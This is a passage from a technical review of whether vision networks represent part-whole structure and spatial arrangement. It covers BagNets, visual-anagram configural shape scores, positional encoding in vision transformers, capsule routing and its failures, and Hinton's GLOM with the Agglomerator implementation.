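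The evidence for that delay is thin. To four decimal places, the depth error at layer 5 is also 0.0875. A more flexible probe did best on depth at layer 6 and on boundaries at layers 6 and 7, so its results show no delay. Results from earlier layers do support a smaller difference. At layer 3, the boundary probe had reached 0.817, close to its peak, while the depth error was still 0.108 and did not fall to 0.089 until layer 4.

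Even a reliable three-layer delay wouldn't reveal a part-of link. The edge of a table is not part of the table's distance from the camera. Both are facts about the same image patch, and one may take more computation to work out. Sanghavi also removed the depth probe's single direction from the network's activity, which raised the probe's error by 49% to 165%. This shows that the probe depends on that direction, but not that the network uses it to recognise anything, let alone that the network uses boundaries to compute depth.

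Other circuits don't go from parts to wholes. In InceptionV1, the car feature feeds neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs, though a car is not part of a dog. In the Granny Smith circuit, green comes before the apple, but green is a property of the apple rather than a part. A network can also recognise a whole before one of its parts. For instance, it might recognise a bicycle by its outline several layers before it identifies the bell on the handlebars. Layers and levels do line up in the random hierarchy model, because each layer's filters can be made to cover exactly one more level of the tree. The layers of a vision transformer don't match the parts of a bicycle in this way.

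## Whether networks represent how parts are arranged

Biederman's cup and bucket differ only in where the handle joins. A network could have a reliable feature for each part and a link from each part to the whole, and still confuse the two objects if none of its activity depended on where the handle joins. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether a network represents arrangement.

### Positions, offsets and roles

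Suppose a bucket's handle is in row 2 of the patch grid and its body is in row 6, both in column 5. These are their absolute positions. The handle's position relative to the body is four rows up. If the bucket moves three columns to the right, both absolute positions change but the relative position stays the same.

A relation bound to roles is more general. "On top of" has one role for the upper thing and one for the lower, and swapping the things that fill them gives a different arrangement. If a network had only "handle", "body" and "four rows apart" active together, it couldn't distinguish a handle on top of a body from a body on top of a handle. Greff's red apple and green pear raise the same problem. The relation can also take new fillers, such as a lid on top of a jar.

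Shuffling the pieces of an image shows whether a network depends on position in some way. Shifting the whole object helps separate dependence on absolute position from dependence on relative position. To show that a network represents "on top of" as a general relation, a researcher would also need to test it on parts that did not appear together in training.

### Recognition from a bag of patches

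The early evidence suggested that networks hardly need arrangement at all. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that can't use it except within small squares of the image. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1-by-1 filters replace many of the 3-by-3 ones. A 1-by-1 filter takes no input from neighbouring cells, so receptive fields stop growing at 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. The network computes 2,048 features $h(x_i)$ for each small square $x_i$, and its evidence for class $c$ is an average over all $N$ squares:

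$$\ell_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_c \cdot h(x_i).$$

A network that averages the evidence from small squares of an image gives the same result however the squares are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

BagNet's top five predictions included the correct ImageNet class 87.6% of the time when it used 33-pixel squares, each about 2% of the image. The figure was 80.5% with 17-pixel squares, about the level of AlexNet. BagNets also used evidence outside the object, often identifying the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it.

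This shows that a network can classify most ImageNet photographs correctly without representing how the parts fit together, so high accuracy on ImageNet is no evidence of an object model. Brendel and Bethge's evidence on whether ordinary networks work the same way is mixed. They scrambled images with an algorithm that keeps the statistics of local features but destroys the overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 79.4%. They describe it as little affected, but its error rate doubled. The algorithm matches hidden-layer statistics, so it preserves the kind of feature VGG responds to, and it doesn't work for ResNets or DenseNets.

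They also masked squares of the image one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects add up to the joint effect as long as the squares are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for squares more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks. Additive effects don't rule out sensitivity to position either, because a network could give a wheel more weight at the bottom of the picture than at the top and still add the effects together.

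### Silhouettes with a flipped lower half

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, used animal silhouettes to remove texture. They also made a second version that disrupts each animal's configuration but preserves its local features. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as cutting each silhouette along its horizontal midline, flipping the lower half and rejoining the halves. According to eeDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*, these "Frankensteins" confused people but not convolutional networks.

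Earlier experiments had suggested the same thing. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes one study in which networks classified about 40% of object silhouettes correctly, and another in which they used texture to classify a teapot that was textured like a golf ball. The second study's researchers concluded that networks have access to local pieces of contour but seem to have no access to global shape.

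The Frankenstein result supports a narrower conclusion, that a network doesn't need the arrangement of parts to classify these images. A bear with its lower half reversed still has a bear's ears and paws, and "bear" is still the best available answer. The network might use the arrangement if the local features were ambiguous. Doshi and colleagues add that flipping half of a symmetric silhouette changes nothing, and that plain black shapes can hide subtle differences in configuration. A stricter test would use images whose local features aren't enough to identify the object.

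### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

Doshi and colleagues made such images by adapting an existing method for generating visual anagrams. Each anagram is a pair of pictures, such as a wolf and an elephant, built from the same 16 square pieces in different places.

The anagrams come from a diffusion image generator, which starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a text description. To make an anagram, the generator estimates the noise twice at every step. It makes the first estimate using a description of a wolf. The program then shuffles the picture's 16 squares, and the generator makes the second estimate using a description of an elephant. The program moves the squares of the second estimate back to their original places, adds the two estimates and uses the sum to remove noise. After many steps, the same squares look like a wolf in one order and an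 elephant in the other. All the descriptions ask for black paint on a grey background, so that texture doesn't reveal the animal.

The configural shape score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which a network names both animals correctly:

$$\mathrm{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\big].$$

Here $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures in pair $i$, $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are the correct animals, and the bracket equals 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. A network that ignores arrangement gives the same answer to both pictures, so it can get half the pictures right and still score zero. With nine animals to choose from, guessing scores $1/9 \times 1/9$, or about 1.2%.

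The main set has 72 pairs of pictures. To get a human baseline, Doshi and colleagues showed people each of the 144 pictures for three quarters of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and asked them to choose among the nine animals.

### How 86 models scored

The highest scores, which approached the human baseline, came from vision transformers trained either without labels, such as DINOv2, or to match images with text, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP. BagNets scored close to chance. The table gives Doshi and colleagues' figures for several models.

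| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Images only | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| BagNet-33 | Class labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| BagNet-17 | Class labels | 55.1% | 1.4% |
| BagNet-9 | Class labels | 41.4% | 2.8% |

SigLIP and the label-trained ViT-B/16 have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but SigLIP solved 56 of the 72 pairs and the ViT-B/16 solved 17. The largest EVA-CLIP model also solved 56, and an ordinary ResNet-50 solved 12.

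Researchers had previously measured shape processing by showing networks pictures that combine, for example, a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, and counting how often a network chose the cat. Several training methods raise that count, including training on pictures with altered textures, but they hardly changed the CSS. A network can choose shape more often on the older test because it responds less to texture, without getting better at processing shape.

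A larger set of 1,440 pairs gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of scores. BagNet-33 failed even though its windows can straddle the seams between pieces, which is good evidence that networks didn't rely on seam features that fit within 33 pixels. It is weaker evidence against features that span two whole neighbouring pieces, each of which is 64 pixels wide. The pieces in the two inputs also aren't exactly identical, because cropping removes 16 pixels from each side of the picture, which trims the pieces at the edges. BagNets' low scores suggest that this trimming provides few useful cues.

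For supervised convolutional networks, these results agree with the older ones. But they also show that insensitivity to arrangement is not a property of deep networks in general, although the older studies had led people to treat it as one. The best models in Doshi's comparison name both animals in more than three quarters of pairs, which they could not do if they responded to the pieces in the same way regardless of arrangement.

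The cause of the difference is less certain. Doshi and colleagues credit training that rewards agreement between local and global views, such as DINOv2's matching of small crops to the whole photograph. But SigLIP and the label-trained transformer also differ in their training images and in how they gave their answers. SigLIP compared each picture with text prompts for the animals, while the label-trained transformer chose among ImageNet classes that the researchers grouped into nine. Some label-trained transformers with a different way of encoding position scored above 50%, so training on class labels does not rule out a higher score.

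### Attention to distant patches

Patches in a vision transformer exchange information only through attention, so Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2, one layer at a time. They let each patch attend either only to patches within one or two steps or only to patches further away. The class token could still attend to everything.

Restricting the middle layers to nearby patches sharply lowered the CSS, while restricting them to distant patches had little or no effect. The label-trained ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches. Doshi and colleagues say attention beyond two patches is both necessary and sufficient for the score, but the experiment does not show that it is sufficient, because all the other layers could still use nearby patches.

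They also compared the internal activity for pairs of pictures. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces had more similar activity than two wolves made from different pieces. After the midpoint the order reversed, and by the end sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces mattered most throughout.

### What happens to position in deeper layers

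Rotary encoding is an alternative to the learned position vectors of the standard vision transformer. It rotates the queries and keys inside attention by amounts that depend on position. If $R_p$ is the rotation for position $p$, then

$$(R_p\, q)\cdot(R_r\, k) = q \cdot (R_{r-p}\, k),$$

so the match between a query at $p$ and a key at $r$ depends on the offset $r - p$ and not on either position alone. The label-trained ViT-B/16 scored 23.6% with learned absolute positions and 51.4% with rotary encoding. Another relative scheme gave 38.9%, and the best variant, which combined a form of rotary encoding with absolute positions, gave 52.8%. This suggests that access to relative position helps, though differences in how the variants were trained could account for some of the gain.

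*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) follows the position signal through the layers of DINOv2 and a label-trained ViT-B/16. It splits the token at position $p$ of image $x$ into three terms:

$$f^{(p)}(x) = \mu + \mu_{\text{pos}}^{(p)} + \mu_{\text{con}}^{(p)}(x).$$

Each token can be written as the sum of three terms. The first is the average over all images and positions. The second is the difference between that average and the average token at position $p$, and the third is the remainder, which depends on the particular image. In DINOv2, the position terms kept the layout of a two-dimensional grid through every layer. In the label-trained network, they collapsed almost to a line by layer 5, so patches no longer had the same neighbours as in the image. A larger share of DINOv2's attention also went to interactions between content and position.

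This fits the two networks' scores on anagrams, but the comparison covers only two networks and doesn't alter the position signal in either. The position term also includes some image content, because an average over photographs reflects whatever usually appears in each place, such as sky at the top. The term codes the absolute positions of parts rather than their positions relative to each other. Later layers could use a neat grid in the activity to work out that a handle is above a body, but the grid's presence doesn't show that they do.

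*When Models See Wholes*, a conference abstract by Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), extends the finding about intact positional structure to high-scoring models in general. It also reports that removing the influence of context in the middle layers makes the CSS collapse. That intervention acts on attention, so it removes information about what the other patches contain as well as where they are.

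In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) exchanged the positional features among patches in transformers with absolute encoding, and ImageNet-style top-1 accuracy fell by 24 to 31 percentage points. Transformers with rotary encoding rebuilt position inside attention when the researchers withheld it. Disabling the rotations in the attention head that did most of this rebuilding hurt accuracy more than disabling them in any other head. Position therefore affects classification, though some of the fall after the exchange may come from giving later layers unfamiliar combinations of content and position. Classification accuracy also doesn't separate the position of each part from the relations between parts.

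### Solving an anagram without comparing parts

A simple scoring rule shows why that separation matters. Suppose an anagram had only two pieces, a triangle and a bar, and looked like a wolf with the triangle on top and an elephant with the bar on top. A network could give "wolf" one point for a triangle in the top half and one for a bar in the bottom half, and give "elephant" one point for each of the opposite placements. The right animal would score 2 to 0 in both pictures, although the network never compares the triangle with the bar.

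This rule uses only absolute position, and it would fail if the wolf moved down until its triangle was in the bottom half. The masking experiments suggest that DINOv2 does something more complicated, because it needs information from distant patches. But a model can get a high CSS without representing relative position, let alone a relation with roles.

The generator also cuts the picture into equal squares rather than ordinary parts such as ears or feet, so the same square might contain half an ear in the wolf and some of a foot in the elephant. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that their test concerns the configuration of whole objects and doesn't directly examine how parts make up objects.

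### Comparing two objects

Sameness is the best-studied example of a relation that networks might represent internally. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers on pictures of two small objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. The network had to decide whether the objects matched in both shape and colour. In a harder task, it had to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation. A pair of red squares and a pair of blue circles count as the same, because the objects within each pair match. The network therefore has to judge each pair first and then compare the judgments.

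Networks pretrained on captions (CLIP) or with DINOv2's method reached at least 97% on both tasks. In CLIP's early layers, patches attended mainly to other patches of the same object, most strongly at layer 3. Attention between the objects in a pair peaked at layer 5 or 6, and in the harder task, attention between the two pairs peaked after that. Lepori and colleagues call the within-object stage perceptual and the between-object stage relational.

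Interventions supported this account. Those made in the perceptual stage could replace an object's colour with one from another picture without affecting its shape, and the network's answer changed accordingly. From layer 5 onwards, the same replacement no longer worked, as expected if the comparison had already happened.

They then tested whether the comparison depends on familiar colours and shapes by inserting artificial colour or shape vectors, either identical or different, into the network's representations of both objects. The network's answer was usually right when the new vectors were sums of familiar ones and less often right when they were blends. The method failed with random vectors. The comparison is therefore more general than a memorised list of objects, but it doesn't extend to arbitrary vectors.

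In the harder task, a linear probe could classify each pair as "same" or "different" from about layer 5 onwards. Adding the probe's "different" direction to a matching pair at layer 5 made the network behave as if the pair didn't match, whatever objects it contained. Adding the direction for the pair's correct label had little effect. The intervention didn't work in deeper layers, even though the probe still did.

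The same two stages did not appear in every network, and transformers trained from scratch did poorly. Lepori and colleagues therefore tried adding two training losses to impose the structure. One made the network store shape and colour separately, and the other encouraged attention to follow the stages in order.

| Task | Added loss | Test accuracy | Accuracy on new shape-colour combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
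| Two objects | None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Two objects | Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Two objects | Staged attention | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Two pairs | None | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Two pairs | Separate shape and colour | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Two pairs | Staged attention | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Two pairs | Both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either loss alone was enough for two objects, but comparing pairs required both. Even with both, accuracy fell by almost 17 points on combinations of shape and colour that were not in the training data.

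### From sensitivity to an explicit relation

A network is sensitive to arrangement if moving the pieces changes its answer appropriately, and the anagrams show that DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP are. If a network also represented the relation between parts explicitly, a researcher should be able to read from its activity that the handle is on top of the body, change that relation without changing either part, and find the same code when a lid is on top of a jar.

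InceptionV1's car neuron is sensitive to how parts are arranged, but it has no reusable representation of "above". Its weights favour windows above wheels, but they are specific to window, wheel and car features, so they would not apply to a handle and a bucket.

Lepori's "same" direction comes closer. Researchers can read it and change it, and it works for many different pairs of objects. But sameness is symmetric, so a code for "same" can leave out which object has which role, whereas a code for "on top of" must include it. The networks had also received further training on the comparison task, so the experiment shows what a transformer can learn, but not what it does when it recognises a bucket.

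A comparable experiment for parts would train a probe to tell "handle above body" from "handle beside body" and test it on lids and jars. The probe would also have to distinguish a lid on a jar from a jar on a lid, since a representation that ignored which part was on top would treat them alike. The researcher would then add the "beside" direction to the tokens of a bucket without changing the features for handle and body. If the network used the relation to recognise objects, its answer should move from "bucket" towards "cup".

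## Networks designed to build a part-whole tree

Engineers can design a network to assemble the nodes and links of a part-whole tree as it runs, instead of searching for them in a trained network. Capsule networks do this by reserving a group of neurons for each type of part. GLOM, a later design, gives every location in the image a stack of vectors, one for each level of the tree.

### How a part predicts its whole

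A capsule is a group of neurons that represents one type of part or object and outputs a vector. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017), the vector's length is always below 1 and represents the probability that the part or object is present. The vector's direction represents its pose (position, size and orientation) and other properties, such as the thickness of a pen stroke.

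Each capsule uses its vector to predict the pose of every whole that the part might belong to. Suppose a front-wheel capsule simply listed the wheel's horizontal position and its diameter. If a bicycle's centre lies 0.75 wheel diameters behind the front hub, and the bicycle is 2.5 wheel diameters long, then a fixed matrix turns the wheel's pose into the bicycle's:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 100 \\ 40 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 70 \\ 100 \end{pmatrix}.$$

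A wheel at position 100 with a diameter of 40 therefore predicts a bicycle centred at 70 with a length of 100. If the camera moves closer and the diameter doubles to 80, the same matrix predicts a centre at 40 and a length of 200. Changing the viewpoint changes the pose but not the matrix, because the matrix describes how the wheel fits into the bicycle. A bucket's handle and a cup's handle would need different matrices. In a real capsule network, nobody assigns meanings to the entries of the vectors, and training sets the matrices.

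### Routing by agreement

One wheel could belong to a bicycle or a cart, so the network has to choose. It does so by checking which whole the parts agree on. Let $u_i$ be the output of part capsule $i$ and $W_{ij}$ the matrix that connects it to whole $j$. The part's prediction, or vote, is $\hat u_{j|i} = W_{ij}u_i$. The network adds up the votes for each whole and shrinks the total to a length below 1:

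$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i}, \qquad v_j = \frac{\lVert s_j\rVert^2}{1+\lVert s_j\rVert^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\lVert s_j\rVert}.$$

The coupling $c_{ij}$ is the share of part $i$'s output that goes to whole $j$. Each part's couplings add up to 1, and they come from running scores $b_{ij}$ that start at zero:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(b_{ik})}, \qquad b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat u_{j|i}\cdot v_j.$$

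The update raises a part's score for a whole when the part's vote points in the same direction as the whole's current vector. The survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022) calls the steps voting, agreement and update. The network runs them anew for each image, during both training and inference.

In this example, the parts are a wheel and a frame, and the candidate wholes are a bicycle and a cart. Both parts vote (2, 0) for the bicycle. For the cart, the wheel votes (2, 0) and the frame votes (0, 2), so their votes place the cart differently. In the first round every coupling is 0.5. The bicycle's total is (2, 0), which shrinks to a length of 4/5 = 0.8, and the cart's total is (1, 1), which shrinks to a length of 2/3. Each part's agreement is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 with the bicycle and about 0.94 with the cart. With these as the new scores, the bicycle gets 66% of each part's output in the next round.

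| Round | Share of each part's output sent to the bicycle | Length of bicycle vector | Length of cart vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.16 |

After three rounds, the bicycle is almost certainly present and the cart almost certainly absent, even though every vote had the same length. The couplings then serve as part-of links, so the tree for this image places a wheel and a frame under a bicycle. Sabour and colleagues compare forming the tree from the fixed network to carving a sculpture from rock.

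### What the first capsule network did

The first network with this routing had only one layer of links. It fed 1,152 low-level capsules, each with 8 numbers, into 10 capsules for the digits 0 to 9, each with 16 numbers. During training, a second network redrew the input image from the correct digit's 16 numbers, which favored numbers that kept details of the digit's pose.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network misclassified 0.25% of test images. A convolutional network with four times as many parameters misclassified 0.39%. Routing contributed little here. With redrawing, using three rounds of routing instead of one lowered the error from 0.29% to 0.25%, a difference of four images out of 10,000. Without redrawing, the error was 0.34% with one round and 0.35% with three.

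Routing made more difference when two digits overlapped, by 80% on average. The error fell from 7.5% with one round of routing to 5.2% with three, compared with 8.1% for the convolutional network. Deciding which stroke belongs to which digit should help with such images.

Sabour and colleagues also trained both types of network on digits that varied in position and tested them on affNIST, whose digits are also slightly rotated, stretched or slanted. The capsule network got 79% right and the convolutional network 66%, though they had been almost equally accurate on ordinary digits.

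None of these results shows that the network built a part-whole tree. When Sabour and colleagues changed one entry of a digit's vector at a time and redrew the digit, one entry nearly always controlled its width. For a 6, separate entries controlled the size of the loop and the length of the stroke above it. The network had stored information about parts as properties of the whole. The loop may also have had a separate capsule in a lower layer, but the researchers didn't look for one.

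### Looking for the parse tree

Before anyone can read a capsule network's couplings as a parse tree, at least four things have to be true:

- Each capsule stands for a particular part, so it is active when that part is visible and inactive otherwise.
- The capsule stays active when the object moves, turns or changes size.
- The links change with the image, so that a wheel goes to the bicycle in one photograph and to the cart in another.
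- The network's answer depends on those links.

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested these assumptions on 121 versions of the network with up to eight layers of links. They used affNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Their main example, which they trained ten times, has 16 capsules in each of four layers and ten digit capsules at the top.

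The first assumption failed at the lowest layer, where all 16 capsules were active for every image. A capsule that represents a loop should be inactive for an image of a 1, so these capsules can't represent parts that some digits have and others lack. The directions of their vectors might still encode such information, but then the active nodes of the tree would no longer indicate which parts are present.

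In the higher layers, by contrast, many capsules were dead, meaning they were hardly ever active for any image. On average, 56% were dead in the third layer and 63% in the fourth, which left about six live capsules in the fourth layer for ten digits. Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that the tree can't carry separate information for each digit, which slightly overstates the problem, since digits can share parts and six parts can form many combinations. Deeper networks lost even more capsules. In one with five layers of links, 29 of the 32 capsules in one layer were dead.

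The capsules also failed to stay active when the viewpoint changed. The researchers compared each capsule's lengths on a set of images with its lengths on transformed copies. In every layer below the top one, the two sets matched less as the rotation, slant, scaling or shift increased.

To test whether the links change, they measured how much each coupling varied across images. Suppose a capsule has $n$ possible wholes, always sends its whole output to one of them, and chooses each equally often. The standard deviation of each coupling is then

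$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)}.$$

Mitterreiter and colleagues divided the observed standard deviation by this ideal, so 0 means the links never change and 1 means they change as much as in the ideal case. From the lowest layer of links to the highest, the average ratios were 0.30, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.38. They multiplied the ratio by the number of live targets to get an effective number of destinations per capsule, which was below 2 in both middle layers. They call this routing almost static.

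"Almost static" is a strong term for couplings that vary by a quarter to a third of the maximum. The effective number of destinations is low in the middle layers largely because few capsules there are alive. Even so, the network has little opportunity to build different trees for different images.

Finally, they trained versions in which all couplings stayed equal, so that no tree could form. In all 21 affNIST models for which they list both results, accuracy was 3 to 8 percentage points higher with equal couplings. The best model rose from 88% to 92%. The resistance to distortion that Sabour and colleagues had reported therefore doesn't require routing by agreement.

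Mitterreiter and colleagues say the same of CIFAR-10, but their own results contradict this. Routing by agreement matched or beat equal couplings in all 21 models they list. In three of the deeper models, the version with equal couplings hardly learned, reaching only 13% to 21% accuracy. So routing can help a network train, but it didn't make deep trees useful. The best accuracy still fell from 79% with two layers of links to 69% with four and 43% with six.

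### Why capsules die

The dead capsules have a mathematical explanation. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the error $L$ would change with that weight. For a capsule below the top layer,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat u_{j|i}}\,u_i^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = \sum_j W_{ij}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat u_{j|i}}.$$

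The gradient for the matrix is proportional to the capsule's activity, and the gradient for the activity is proportional to the matrix. If the matrix and the activity both shrink a hundredfold, so do their gradients, and training can barely reactivate the capsule. Mitterreiter and colleagues tracked one network's training and found that capsules that reached zero stayed there. The digit capsules at the top avoid this because the labels act on them directly.

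In a capsule network, each part divides its output among the wholes, so a whole can receive almost no input. Self-attention in a transformer has a similar formula but avoids this problem, because each receiving token divides its attention among the senders, with weights that always add up to 1.

Routing also requires a lot of computation. The time for one layer with $n$ vectors of length $d$ grows as $n^2d^2$, compared with $n^2d + nd^2$ for attention. With 196 vectors of length 64, routing takes about 48 times as much work as attention, ignoring constant factors. For ordinary ImageNet photographs, the original design would need over 44 billion parameters in its routing layer alone, because its number of low-level capsules grows with image size.

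### What defenders of capsules can say

Capsule networks do appear to work on the data they were built for. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) reports that they are more accurate than a convolutional baseline on four small datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and very good at separating overlapping digits. But higher accuracy isn't evidence that they build a part-whole tree, as the affNIST models with equal couplings show.

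Mitterreiter and colleagues tested only the original capsule network design, which uses one kind of routing. They think their claims apply to many other versions, and they expect similar problems wherever parts divide their outputs in the same way, but they didn't test this. They also suspect that the problems come partly from the convolutional layers that supply the lowest capsules, and other designers could replace those layers.

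Stacked capsule autoencoders, which Kosiorek and colleagues introduced in 2019, learn without labels and try to obtain better low-level parts. Hinton, one of their designers, gives the example of an eye drawn as a circle. The circle has no orientation and could be either the left eye or the right, so it can't predict the face's pose precisely by itself. Stacked capsule autoencoders use a transformer to pass information between the parts before each one predicts the pose of the whole, which should resolve such ambiguities.

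Hinton nevertheless came to think capsules have a more basic weakness. A designer has to decide whether a car's headlight and a person's eye are the same type of part. If they share a capsule, its activity doesn't indicate whether the whole is a car or a face. If they have separate capsules, the network can't use the fact that both come in pairs near the front of something. He concedes that capsules have succeeded only on small datasets. By 2023, according to Mitterreiter and colleagues, the best capsule network classified 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while the best convolutional networks and transformers reached 90% or more.

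### GLOM

Hinton's GLOM uses an identical column of neurons at every image location instead of reserving neurons for types of part. Each column holds one vector, or embedding, for each level of the part-whole hierarchy, and about five levels would be reasonable. A column over someone's nostril might hold vectors for the nostril, the nose, the face and the person. Headlights and eyes can therefore have partly similar vectors without being the same type.

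The tree consists of groups of locations that have nearly the same vector at some level. Hinton calls these groups islands of agreement. Here is how five locations in a bicycle photograph might look, with each name standing for a vector.

| Location | Subpart level | Part level | Object level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front tyre | front tyre | front wheel | bicycle |
| Front hub | front hub | front wheel | bicycle |
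| Rear tyre | rear tyre | rear wheel | bicycle |
| Saddle | saddle cover | saddle | bicycle |
| Grass seen through the frame | grass blades | lawn | garden |

The two locations with the "front wheel" vector form one node. Its parent is the node one level up at the same locations. The two wheels can be separate nodes because their vectors include their poses. Islands don't have to be connected, so the grass inside the frame can belong to the same island as the rest of the lawn.

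The islands have to form gradually. Let $e_\ell(x,t)$ be the vector at location $x$ and level $\ell$ after $t$ steps. Each step replaces it with a weighted average of four contributions:

$$e_\ell(x,t{+}1) = \alpha_1\, f_\ell\big(e_{\ell-1}(x,t)\big) + \alpha_2\, g_\ell\big(e_{\ell+1}(x,t),x\big) + \alpha_3\, e_\ell(x,t) + \alpha_4 \sum_y a_{xy}\,e_\ell(y,t).$$

The network $f_\ell$ predicts the whole from the part below it, such as a bicycle from a wheel. The network $g_\ell$ works in the other direction, and it also receives the location, so the same face vector can produce a nose in one place and a mouth in another. The third contribution is the vector's own previous value. The last is an average over nearby locations, weighted by similarity:

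$$a_{xy} = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, e_\ell(x)\cdot e_\ell(y)\big)}{\sum_z \exp\big(\beta\, e_\ell(x)\cdot e_\ell(z)\big)}.$$

Suppose two neighbours have similarities of 1 and 0 to the current location. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 when $\beta = 1$, and 0.993 and 0.007 when $\beta = 5$. Hinton suggests that $\beta$ could increase as the system settles, so that each location first draws on several groups and then joins one.

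A circular eye can begin with a vague prediction of the face, which becomes more precise as information arrives from higher levels and from neighbouring locations. These refinable predictions replace the fixed votes of capsules.

Hinton proposes training GLOM to fill in missing regions of images, with an additional reward for agreement between levels. If only agreement were rewarded, the network could maximize the reward by making all its vectors the same. He hopes to reduce this tendency by making each location's vectors resemble those at only some other locations.

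His paper says at the start that it doesn't describe a working system, and it reports no experiments. The design also assumes that islands at one level fit inside islands at the next, which still needs to be checked. In the pure design, locations with identical part vectors make identical predictions about the object, which favours nesting. But the average that sets each location's object vector also includes contributions from its neighbours and the level above, so part of a wheel could be grouped with the bicycle and the rest with the road.

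### Agglomerator

Garau, Bisagno and colleagues (2022) soon built a working version, Agglomerator, in *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks*. Agglomerator uses Hinton's four contributions with learned weights. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, small convolutional layers produce an 8-by-8 grid of locations, each with its own column. In the main experiments, the columns have three levels of 128 numbers each and run for six steps.

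The table gives error rates from Garau and colleagues, in per cent. SmallNORB contains images of five kinds of toy, and CIFAR-100 has 100 categories. Models marked with an asterisk were first trained on larger collections of photographs.

| Model | Parameters | SmallNORB | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original capsule network | 6.8 million | 2.70 | 0.25 | 10.6 | 82.0 |
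| Agglomerator | 72 million | 0.01 | 0.30 | 11.15 | 40.97 |
| VGG* | 20 million | – | – | 7.74 | 28.05 |
| Large vision transformer* | 632 million | – | – | 0.85 | 6.75 |

Agglomerator performs far better than the original capsule network on 100 categories, but has ten times as many parameters. It still performs much worse than ordinary networks on CIFAR, although the additional training data make that comparison unfair.

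There is much less evidence for a tree. Garau and colleagues show the vectors for a few digits and photographs as arrows, after reducing each vector from 128 numbers to two. In a picture of an aeroplane, the arrows differ at the lowest level, form several groups at the middle levels, and form two groups at the top, one for the object and one for the background. They don't report a score for how well the groups match parts that people have outlined. Averaging over neighbours tends to produce larger and smoother regions at higher levels anyway, so larger regions aren't enough to show that the network has found wings and a tail.

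The training also differs from Hinton's proposal. Agglomerator first learns to give images of the same class similar outputs, and then learns to name the class. Both steps use class labels, and neither trains the network to fill in missing regions. Garau and colleagues acknowledge that the top-level vectors for the aeroplane and the sky end up close together, because training encourages every location to agree on what the image shows. In a part-whole tree, those vectors should differ, since the sky isn't part of the aeroplane.

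Removing attention between columns hardly changed the CIFAR-10 error, which was 12.7% without attention and 12.8% with it after 100 passes through the data. Garau and colleagues say attention is key to the islands. If so, the network can classify about as well without the islands, so it is doubtful that they explain its answers.

Agglomerator's outputs for whole images also group animals together and vehicles together. The paper presents this as part of the network's interpretability, but the grouping is a hierarchy of categories and doesn't show whether the network represents parts such as wings or wheels.

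### Marking groups by phase

GLOM marks the members of a group by giving them the same vector. A network can also mark them by timing. If its neurons behave like oscillators, those that represent the same object can become active and inactive together, while those that represent different objects do so at different times.

A complex number, $re^{i\theta}$, can represent a feature's activity compactly, where $r$ is how strongly the feature is present and the phase $\theta$ is the point the activity has reached in its cycle. In Greff's example of a red apple and a green pear, "red" and "apple" could both have a phase of 20° while "green" and "pear" have a phase of 200°. With a green apple and a red pear, "green" and "apple" would share a phase instead. Löwe and colleagues have developed networks of this type since 2022, and Miyato and colleagues proposed artificial neurons that synchronise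 in 2025.
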